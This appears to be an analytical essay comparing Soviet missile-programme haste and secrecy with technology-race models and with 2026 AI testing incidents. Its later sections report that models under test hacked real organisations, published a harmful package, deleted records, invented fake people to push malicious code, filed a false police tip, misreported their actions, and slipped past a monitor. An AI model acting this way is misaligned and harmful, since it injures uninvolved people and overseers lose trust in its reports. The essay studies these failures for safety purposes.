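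Comparing Apollo with the Moscow fire should have made NASA's engineers more worried. If Siddiqi is right about the chamber, Bondarenko was breathing oxygen at less than half of normal air pressure, while the astronauts had more than twice as much oxygen around them as he did. The engineers could also have dismissed the fire as irrelevant, because Apollo had no hotplate and Bondarenko, a trainee, had made an obvious mistake. The death of a fellow space traveller might have persuaded somebody who had not been persuaded by a burnt piece of test equipment, but with seven fires already on record, an eighth would probably not have changed the test.

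Soviet secrecy about spacewalks may have done more harm than secrecy about oxygen fires. In March 1965 Alexei Leonov became the first person to leave a spacecraft in orbit and, according to Oberg, nearly died because he had trouble holding on and moving about. Soviet statements described the walk as effortless. In mid-1966 an American astronaut had the same trouble and was nearly lost. NASA had records of many oxygen fires but almost no experience of spacewalks, so it could have learned something new from an honest Soviet report.

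Khrushchev came to favour disclosure after he left office. When three cosmonauts died in 1971, he said that the government should announce the cause so that scientists could prevent a repetition, and should tell the Americans too. He had been in power when officials hid both the R-16 explosion and Bondarenko's death.

### Control from above and quarrels below

Historians disagree about who was responsible for Soviet practice. In the closing chapter of his NASA history, Siddiqi describes four groups behind the early missile programme: engineers who dreamed of space travel, artillery officers who wanted a powerful new weapon, arms industry managers, and Party leaders. Their aims were compatible for about fifteen years after the war, and the R-7 gave each group something it wanted. After Gagarin's flight their aims diverged. The Strategic Rocket Forces did not want to pay for a Moon rocket,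 and rival designers fought over the remaining money. In Siddiqi's account, the shortage of funds led engineers to skip crucial ground tests of the Moon rocket, the N1.

Barry (1996) argues in the Oxford thesis *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* that the Party's leaders were in charge, approving new projects by decree and deciding when cosmonauts could fly. After 1960 they also used appointments, reorganisations and competition between design bureaux to limit the chief designers' influence. They relied on temporary State Commissions, so no permanent institution had enough standing or expertise to obstruct them.

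Barry's point about the commissions concerns politics, but it also applies to safety. Each commission had to get one missile or spacecraft ready and broke up when that work was done, so it had little reason to build up a staff of safety specialists or write rules that would bind the next commission. The American military offices were permanent and could put the same requirement into successive contracts.

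The two historians differ over the N1's funding. Barry writes that Khrushchev let the armed forces hold the rocket back when it suited him, especially in 1963, but that military opposition no longer hindered the Moon landing project after the government approved it in August 1964. Siddiqi writes that the military continued to withhold money after that date. This dispute matters less than it seems because of when the decisions about the test stand were made. Korolev gave up the stand in 1962, when both accounts agree that the project lacked sufficient military support. When he refused to reopen the question in December 1964, the government's launch date was at least as great an obstacle as the cost.

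Barry and Siddiqi also disagree about how much power the chief designers had. Barry calls them pawns in larger political games, while Siddiqi thinks they had enough power to resist important orders. The Moon projects of 1965 partly support both views. Korolev wanted a single programme under his control. In October the government gave him the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon but made him launch it on a rocket by Vladimir Chelomei, a rival designer, and kept the landing as a separate project. A month earlier, Korolev had chosen a guidance system for that spacecraft from an old ally, Nikolai Pilyugin, although his own engineers warned that it would delay the work by two or three years. The ministry confirmed his choice in November. Officials settled the outline of the programme, but a designer could still make a choice that threatened to delay it.

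Vasily Mishin, who ran the N1 project after Korolev's death, later blamed "monopoly and secrecy", as well as favouritism. He wanted open competition, with independent experts evaluating the proposals. The programme had many rival designers, but each tried to win over a powerful official, and no independent body compared their designs. Mishin had lost his job over the N1 and had reason to blame the system, though he also admitted mistakes of his own.

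The historian Slava Gerovitch connects Soviet designers' choices about how much of a spacecraft's work to automate with arguments over whether cosmonauts were mainly pilots, engineers or researchers. In March 1961, for example, Korolev at first wanted the cosmonaut to leave every control alone, while the air force's representative insisted that trained pilots could be trusted with more. Because Vostok could fly itself, engineers could test almost the whole mission with a mannequin aboard. Automation made it easier to keep losing spacecraft without risking anyone aboard, but it did not protect the technicians who prepared the rocket.

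### What two countries can show

Erickson (2018), in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*, sees wider lessons for developing technology in the race to the Moon. Any such lesson rests on comparing two countries that differed in many ways. The United States was richer and had elections, a free press and private contractors. It also adopted hazard analysis partly from fear of an accidental nuclear launch, a motive with no direct connection to most of the conditions in the table.

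No calculation can separate the effects of the seven conditions. If each is present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, but there are only about a dozen cases here, and several conditions usually appear together. The N1, for example, had a political deadline, public secrecy, rival designers and no complete test stand. The two programmes were not independent either, since each hurried or waited partly because of what it knew about the other.

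The evidence is also uneven. Barry warned in 1996 that the most important Soviet archives were still closed, and that people with access had used their knowledge to settle old scores. Dick and Launius acknowledge that their collection, *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), deals mainly with the American side. Historians therefore probably know more about arguments inside NASA than inside a Soviet commission, which may make the Americans look more willing to argue than they were.

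Comparing projects within one country avoids some of these problems. Nedelin chaired the commissions for both Vostok and the R-16 in 1960, yet the cosmonaut's safety got far more care than the pad crew's. Energia's engineers later had the test stand that the N1's engineers had lacked. All four projects operated under secrecy and one-party rule, so those conditions alone cannot explain why some were more careful than others.

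## What models of technology races say about haste and secrecy

Game theorists describe a technology race with a few numbers, work out what each competitor would do, and then change one number at a time. This is a rough substitute for rerunning the R-16 tests with a later deadline or less secrecy, which historians cannot do. It can show when rivalry would make people careless, but not why Soviet managers acted as they did.

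### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They intended the model to cover other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its technology works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

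Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. It does not care who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. One case has two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1. In the third column's example, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, so A wins.

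| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) | Chance of disaster in the example | Average chance over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ ÷ 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | own capability ÷ (1 + e) | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | gap between the teams ÷ e | 70% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing have no reason to cut corners here. If a team gives up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning rises by about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases roughly cancels the gain.

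When both capabilities are public, A knows that B could score 1.2 by taking no precautions, so A must cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. If A knew only its own capability, it would know that it was probably ahead and would keep its safety level at 0.75.

Knowing the rival's capability makes a race more dangerous when it is close and safer when it is lopsided. If B's capability were 0.5, A could see that it had room for complete safety. With these numbers, close races have more effect on the average, so public knowledge raises the average danger from 33 to 42 per cent. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge instead lowers the danger, from 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability to 42 per cent when they know both. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but it can still be dangerous when there are more competitors. With five teams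 instead of two, the danger when teams know nothing rises from the 0 per cent in the table to 60 per cent.

The model also excludes luck, because the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this so that a better score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.3 wins about 57 per cent of the time, and at 6 it wins about 86 per cent. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a team so little that even close rivals become more careful.

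### Building now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, models two rivals that decide in every period whether to wait or build the technology and, if they build, how powerful a version to attempt. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise over time, and can see its rival's level before choosing.

The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version, which the state understands better, is safer. An attempt may also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. At level 3, a state can build a version that is both safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

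Enmity affects whether a race is more dangerous when it is close or when one side is behind. In one of the draft's numerical examples, building at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and building one level below it carries a 1 per cent risk. A state at level 1 faces the 11 per cent risk if it builds immediately, but if it first catches up to level 2, it can build something equally powerful at a risk of 1 per cent. A state that hates losing, and whose cruder technology has a fair chance of working, will not wait to catch up, so the race is most dangerous while one side is behind. With moderate enmity, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises when it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also linked falling behind to unsafe choices.

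Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Suppose two tied rivals would each have an even chance of winning if both waited for the safe version. Building early is worthwhile if enmity times the chance that an attempt ends the race exceeds twice the risk of disaster. For example, if an attempt has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race and a 1 per cent risk of disaster, both sides can wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.16.

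When the more powerful version of a technology is also riskier, making it safer can increase the chance of disaster by tempting states to use it. In another example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent, and neither uses it if the risk is above about 20 per cent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though further reductions would lower the danger again.

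### Hidden capability and hidden accidents

In these models, secrecy means that a rival does not know how capable a team is, which affects how fast the rival thinks it has to go. The Soviet government also hid what had gone wrong at Baikonur. Hiding an accident is a different kind of secrecy, which keeps other people from learning about the danger and spares managers from having to explain themselves.

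The models largely leave out accident secrecy because their races don't continue after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues allow a disaster only after somebody has won, and Stafford and colleagues end the game when one occurs, so no competitor goes on to hide the accident or learn from it. The R-16's developers, by contrast, went on to fly another missile after the 1960 explosion.

One piece of news can provide both technical knowledge and information about a rival's progress. If the Americans had heard promptly that the R-16 had exploded, they would have learned something about handling storable propellants and also that the new Soviet missile was not ready.

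Even for capability, secrecy looks worse when rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Each firm may be willing to hold back as long as the other does. But if new work stays hidden for a year and the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that cheats can gain half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

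Secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low enough, the firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can hold back despite the secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to compete but not to enforce a bargain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also favours openness. In its model, if all the AI laboratories publish their capability findings at once, they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together.

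### Was the missile race imaginary?

The American missile programme of the late 1950s is a real case of racing against a rival whose capability was hidden. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the Americans were sprinting in a race that was largely imaginary. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Americans learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, while the United States had 40.

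Belfield estimates that the fear of a "missile gap" brought forward the development and stockpiling of these missiles by about five years. In this account, secrecy prolonged the mistake. Officials sidelined the American army and navy's doubts about the estimates, and the government classified the corrected figure above Top Secret.

The Americans had no reliable way of knowing how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev was exaggerating his missile force in the hope that they would give up the contest, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the bluff backfired. The Americans believed they were behind, so they hurried. On this view, their haste was a predictable response to hidden capability, and the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly revealing how small its force was.

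The missile gap was also less real than the race. Belfield says the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against building up its missile force. It did build very few R-7s, but in the same year Khrushchev backed Yangel's R-16, which the country later deployed in large numbers. Fear of a gap cannot have started the American rush either, since the Air Force was already preparing its first missile base in 1956, a year before Sputnik.

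The American build-up after 1961 doesn't fit either side of this argument well. The Americans now knew they were well ahead, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. Better information was not enough to stop the build-up, though it may have been necessary.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American missile build-up as an example of a state taking more risk because it thinks it is behind. But the number of missiles does not show that engineers skipped precautions, and the Air Force began requiring hazard analysis in 1962, during the build-up. In the models, a team can go faster only by being less safe, whereas the Americans spent enough money to expand both their missile force and their safety work.

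### How well the models fit the R-16

In 1960 the Soviet Union resembled the dangerous laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, because it was behind, feared the United States, and had a new missile that might work. In their main model a disaster harms both sides equally, whereas the R-16 explosion killed no Americans. But they found similar results in a version where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

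The November deadline makes more sense as part of a contest at home than as part of the race with the United States, in which a few weeks mattered little. Yangel's R-16 was competing with Korolev's R-9 for Khrushchev's support, and a success in time for the anniversary would have strengthened Yangel's position whatever the Americans did. This is an inference from the rivalry between the bureaux, since neither Yangel nor Nedelin is on record as giving this reason.

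A contest between designers differs from the modelled races. Khrushchev could pick the winner, or keep both missiles, as he did. The designers probably knew more about each other's progress than the American and Soviet governments knew about each other's. If Yangel had lost to Korolev, the Soviet Union would still have had a working missile, so enmity should have been lower than between the superpowers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity makes a race safer. If the domestic contest made the R-16 more dangerous, it probably did so by adding a second reason to hurry.

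The biggest gap in the models is that they don't explain why a crowd was standing near the missile. They give each team a single safety level, as though every precaution slowed it down. A race can explain why the commission would not lose a month by draining the R-16, but clearing the pad would have taken almost no time, and a team in these models never takes a risk that gains it nothing.

### Adding incidents to the models

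Several models from 2025 and 2026 include incidents or the reporting of bad conduct, though most leave out the race. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, describe a company that sells an AI system and a regulator that needs evidence before it can impose a penalty. Because the company controls much of the evidence, it can meet the visible requirements while doing too little to prevent harm. Incident reports give the regulator evidence from another source, so the company expects higher penalties and puts more effort into prevention. This requires a regulator separate from the company. The R-16 programme had none, because the state built the missile, bought it and investigated the explosion.

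*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) presents a model in which factual reports about their conduct push developers towards safety, even without strict regulation, because users can refuse unsafe products.

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) bears more closely on why a programme might keep learning by failure. Its players can see one another's trials but not the results. They always experiment more than they would if the results were public, and in some cases up to twice as much as would be best for the group. This supports the idea that hiding failures prolongs trial and error. But failed trials in this model do not injure anyone, and the Americans often could not see even the Soviet trials, such as the first N1 launch.

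*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which a survivable accident occurs. It concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the competitors much unless it changed what they stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for damage. The R-16 programme is consistent with this, since Brezhnev promised its managers that nobody would be punished, and the investigators wanted a quick return to testing.

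No competitor in these models can decide whether to reveal an accident. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation in which incidents damage companies' reputations with customers, lists whistleblowers and the discovery of hidden failures among its omissions. A model closer to what happened at Baikonur would have to let a team survive its accident, choose whom to tell, and keep competing with rivals who might be about to make the same mistake.

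## AI developers in 2025 and 2026 under the same conditions

The race models leave out what a competitor does after an accident it survives. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, faced that decision in the summer of 2026, when both found that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. They had to decide whom to tell and how long to stop work while still competing with each other.

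### Tests that reached real people

As with a missile, developers and outside testers learn what an AI model can do by running it. Before its release, they have it attempt difficult tasks. In a typical hacking exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The testers usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from using the model to hack, so that they can measure its full ability. Outsiders are safe only if the exercise is isolated from the real internet.

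That separation failed in four incidents that Anthropic analysed on 9 September 2026. In the exercises, which another company had built, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

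The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately opened its own exercise to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. A model acted against real people or organisations in ten of them. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

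In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said it had never before seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 went beyond the task in some runs where it had everything it needed. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a wider conversation about how to test such agents safely. By October the company was more critical of its model and called its conduct "a severe form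 of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Mistaking everything for a simulation does not seem to fully explain the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI by recreating the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the problem is probably not specific to one product.

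### Who sets the deadline

AI companies choose their own release dates. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and it planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called this "breakneck speed".

But release dates could move. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Astra came out some weeks late as a result.

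Anthropic, meanwhile, insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. A developer that pauses alone therefore risks investors seeing it fall behind a rival.

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Anthropic has said that it supports a coordinated slowdown that each side can verify. The weeks OpenAI lost are better evidence that a developer will give up time for safety, because a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown.

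The November anniversary shaped the R-16 repairs, but no published account links the AI test failures to a release date. Speed seems to have contributed less directly. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Who can stop a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier that day, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI researchers raised safety concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within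 its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Jain also spoke of high levels of deception.

OpenAI announced the withdrawal at an awkward time, just before its annual developer conference. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the decision may have delayed the company by about a month. Nedelin's commission had been unwilling to accept a similar delay.

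OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend, that can block a model before staff use it. Testing at this stage is sensible because an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage before it is released to customers. But OpenAI designs the test and decides what counts as passing. Jain also said that the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use is lower.

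Outside evaluators have less power. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts and question employees, who may share confidential information. It can embarrass Anthropic with a bad report, but it cannot prevent a release. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It shut down its own exercise within about an hour of the alarm, but it has no legal power over what Anthropic sells.

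An evaluator also depends on what employees will tell it, which became a matter of dispute in October. On the 9th, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, but that the company objected to how it was done.

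Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing what the researchers disclosed. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality, but other employees may still have concluded that being frank with an evaluator is dangerous. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Unlike the officers at Nedelin's launch pad, an AI researcher can resign and speak to a newspaper, but their job still depends on the company whose product is being tested.

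### Who learns of a failure

AISI published its account on 4 August, seven days after its security team noticed the problem. It had already told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other people affected. The Soviet press took 29 years to describe the R-16 explosion, so the comparison with Baikonur is weak on speed of disclosure.

The developers also disclosed incidents that nobody outside had reported. OpenAI described six more on 16 September, along with a new process for employees to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) added that the company was planning a framework for disclosing such cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents on real websites, including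 some run by American government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic called the impact minimal. It told the agencies and the White House, and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Even so, the organisations running the models often found out late:

| Incident | When somebody noticed | Known effect on outsiders |
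|---|---|---|
| Claude in four misconfigured exercises | The earliest, from January 2026, in August | Harmful package installed, data taken, records deleted |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | A week afterwards | A break-in at another company |
| AISI's exercise, 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Attempts to deceive people; no resulting harm found |
| Claude on real websites | About two months afterwards in one July case | A false tip to the police in that case |

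Anthropic's Claude AI submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", although the tip had been marked as spam.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a task. The search missed some transcripts of tasks with internet access, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but one of Anthropic's other monitoring systems would have missed the worst of the four, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led that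 system to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently thought its targets were simulated. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its own security and the model's readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements about what Claude believed. The investigators of the 1980 explosion at Plesetsk also began with a convenient explanation, which nobody officially corrected for 19 years.

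Publication has let developers learn from each other's failures, which the American missile contractors of the 1960s found difficult. Anthropic based new tests partly on the attack on Hugging Face, a rival's accident. But each company decides how much to reveal. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, because they had asked it not to and because details could expose weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but leaving out this information makes the company's description of the impact hard to check.

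### What the law requires

The incidents raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure, as The Record reported. Two sets of rules already applied to the largest developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act protects employees who work on such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and large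 developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel.

Nobody died or was reported injured in the incidents of 2026, and the deception in AISI's exercise targeted a stranger, not the developer, so most of these cases seem to fall outside California's definition. If so, the public learned of them because the organisations chose to publish, and a less open company could have kept similar cases secret.

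The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, EU law on whistleblowers has protected people who report breaches of the act. That month the Commission also gained the power to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can therefore stop a release in Europe, as an American military office could refuse a missile.

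The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

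Regulators now face a choice similar to Brezhnev's over whether to punish the R-16's managers. If they penalise companies mainly for their own disclosures, the next developer may search its transcripts less thoroughly. Penalties for concealing an incident or leaving a known fault uncorrected would be less likely to discourage such searches.

### Who bears the harm

The R-16 killed people who worked on it, including the marshal who had hurried them. In the AI incidents, the testers were in no danger. The people affected were a volunteer or employee who maintained a piece of software, the customers of a company with an unlucky name, and organisations that had installed a harmful package. The Milwaukee Sun also mentions an OpenAI model that got into the database of Australia's health system. None of these people had agreed to take part in a test, and they could not avoid it because they did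 not know it was happening.

The harm so far has been much smaller than at Baikonur. The testers were also less aware of the danger than Nedelin's commission, at least at first. Anthropic thought its exercises had no connection to the internet. AISI knew about the connection but did not expect a model to use it against people. By early August, though, every large developer had reason to know of the danger. Anthropic tightened its test environments that month but did not suspend live access in all internal evaluations until October, ten weeks after its first disclosure.

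Cutting the connection is the nearest equivalent to clearing the pad. The logic of the R-16 fault tree shows why. Outsiders come to harm only if four conditions hold together:

harm = harmful attempt × open connection × no monitor that blocks it × nobody outside who stops it

In AISI's exercise, the connection was open and no monitor watched the model as it worked, so two of the four conditions were already met. Once the model made its attempt, the outcome depended entirely on the maintainer. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

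Improving a model only makes it less likely to attempt harm. When Anthropic recreated an exercise that had no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a closed connection would have protected outsiders from all three. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

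Agents need some outside tools to show what they can do, so isolation can hide their abilities. AISI therefore justifies each internet connection individually and allows only what the exercise needs.

### Iterative deployment

AI developers have a version of fly-fix-fly, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued for releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems. Developers would learn from how people used each one, and society would have time to adapt. On this view, withholding systems until analysis is complete would be more dangerous, because the first system released would also be the most powerful.

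The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It learned from an accident that it needed one, much as the R-7's engineers learned about the stresses of re-entry by losing warheads. It has since added such exercises to its tests and has found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour.

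However, these failures happened in testing and internal use, so they show that developers can learn from operating a model without releasing it to customers. Anthropic also thinks that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely, so it might never have learned the same lesson from customers' use.

Learning from small failures also requires somebody to notice them, contain them and recover from them. The R-7's managers usually did this, but AI developers did it less reliably. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task. Later agents found and used what it had left behind, so a failure in one run affected later runs.

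The damage was survivable because the models of 2026 were limited. A more capable model might have persuaded the maintainer. Developers who rely on small failures to warn them have to assume that these will come before the serious ones, and that they will recognise the warning in time. Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the worst behaviour before release remains difficult, and gave this as a reason for slowing development.

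Anyone could have found some of the faults before the accident by checking whether the exercise was connected to the internet and whether its task had a solution. People doing a hazard analysis might not have predicted that Mythos 5 would invent a group of supporters for its code, but they would probably have asked what a model with hacking skills, no safeguards and an open connection could do to strangers.

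### Apollo, Challenger and the Hindenburg

The 2026 essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents Apollo as a model of caution. Each flight had to meet set criteria before the next one could go ahead, and review boards could halt the programme. After the fire of January 1967, NASA stopped for twenty months and redesigned the spacecraft. The Soviets "did not pause", according to the essay, and never reached the Moon.

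This history oversimplifies how the two programmes responded to failures. NASA stopped flying astronauts after the Apollo 1 fire, but it launched the first Saturn V ten months later, in November 1967. It also sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had tested the lunar module, a change in the mission order made because the module was late. The Soviet programme also paused. No cosmonaut flew for 18 months after Komarov's death in April 1967. Almost two years separated the N1's second and third launches, though the rocket still lacked a test stand after that wait.

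The essay is stronger on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Because those flights ended safely, managers came to treat the erosion as acceptable, a habit the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. According to the essay, Anthropic showed the same habit when it used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic had described this as a risk it was monitoring. AISI's account of open internet access fits the pattern better, since a practice that had been safe with weaker models continued until a model used that access.

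Among other measures, the essay proposes an independent body with authority to halt a developer's progress, and at least sixty working days for outside evaluation. It also proposes that developers stop using a model to evaluate itself without a documented reason and an independent check. Voskresensky and Mozzhorin had no independent power to halt work when they argued for more ground tests of the N1. The essay appeared before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so its complaint that releases go ahead despite researchers' concerns is no longer true of every case.

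Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned in 2026 that commercial pressure could lead to an AI equivalent of the Hindenburg, the airship whose 1937 fire ended public confidence in airships. The R-16 case suggests that a disaster has this effect only if people hear about it and can do without the technology. The Soviet public did not hear about the 1960 explosion, and the Soviet Union could not do without the missile, which entered service a year later.

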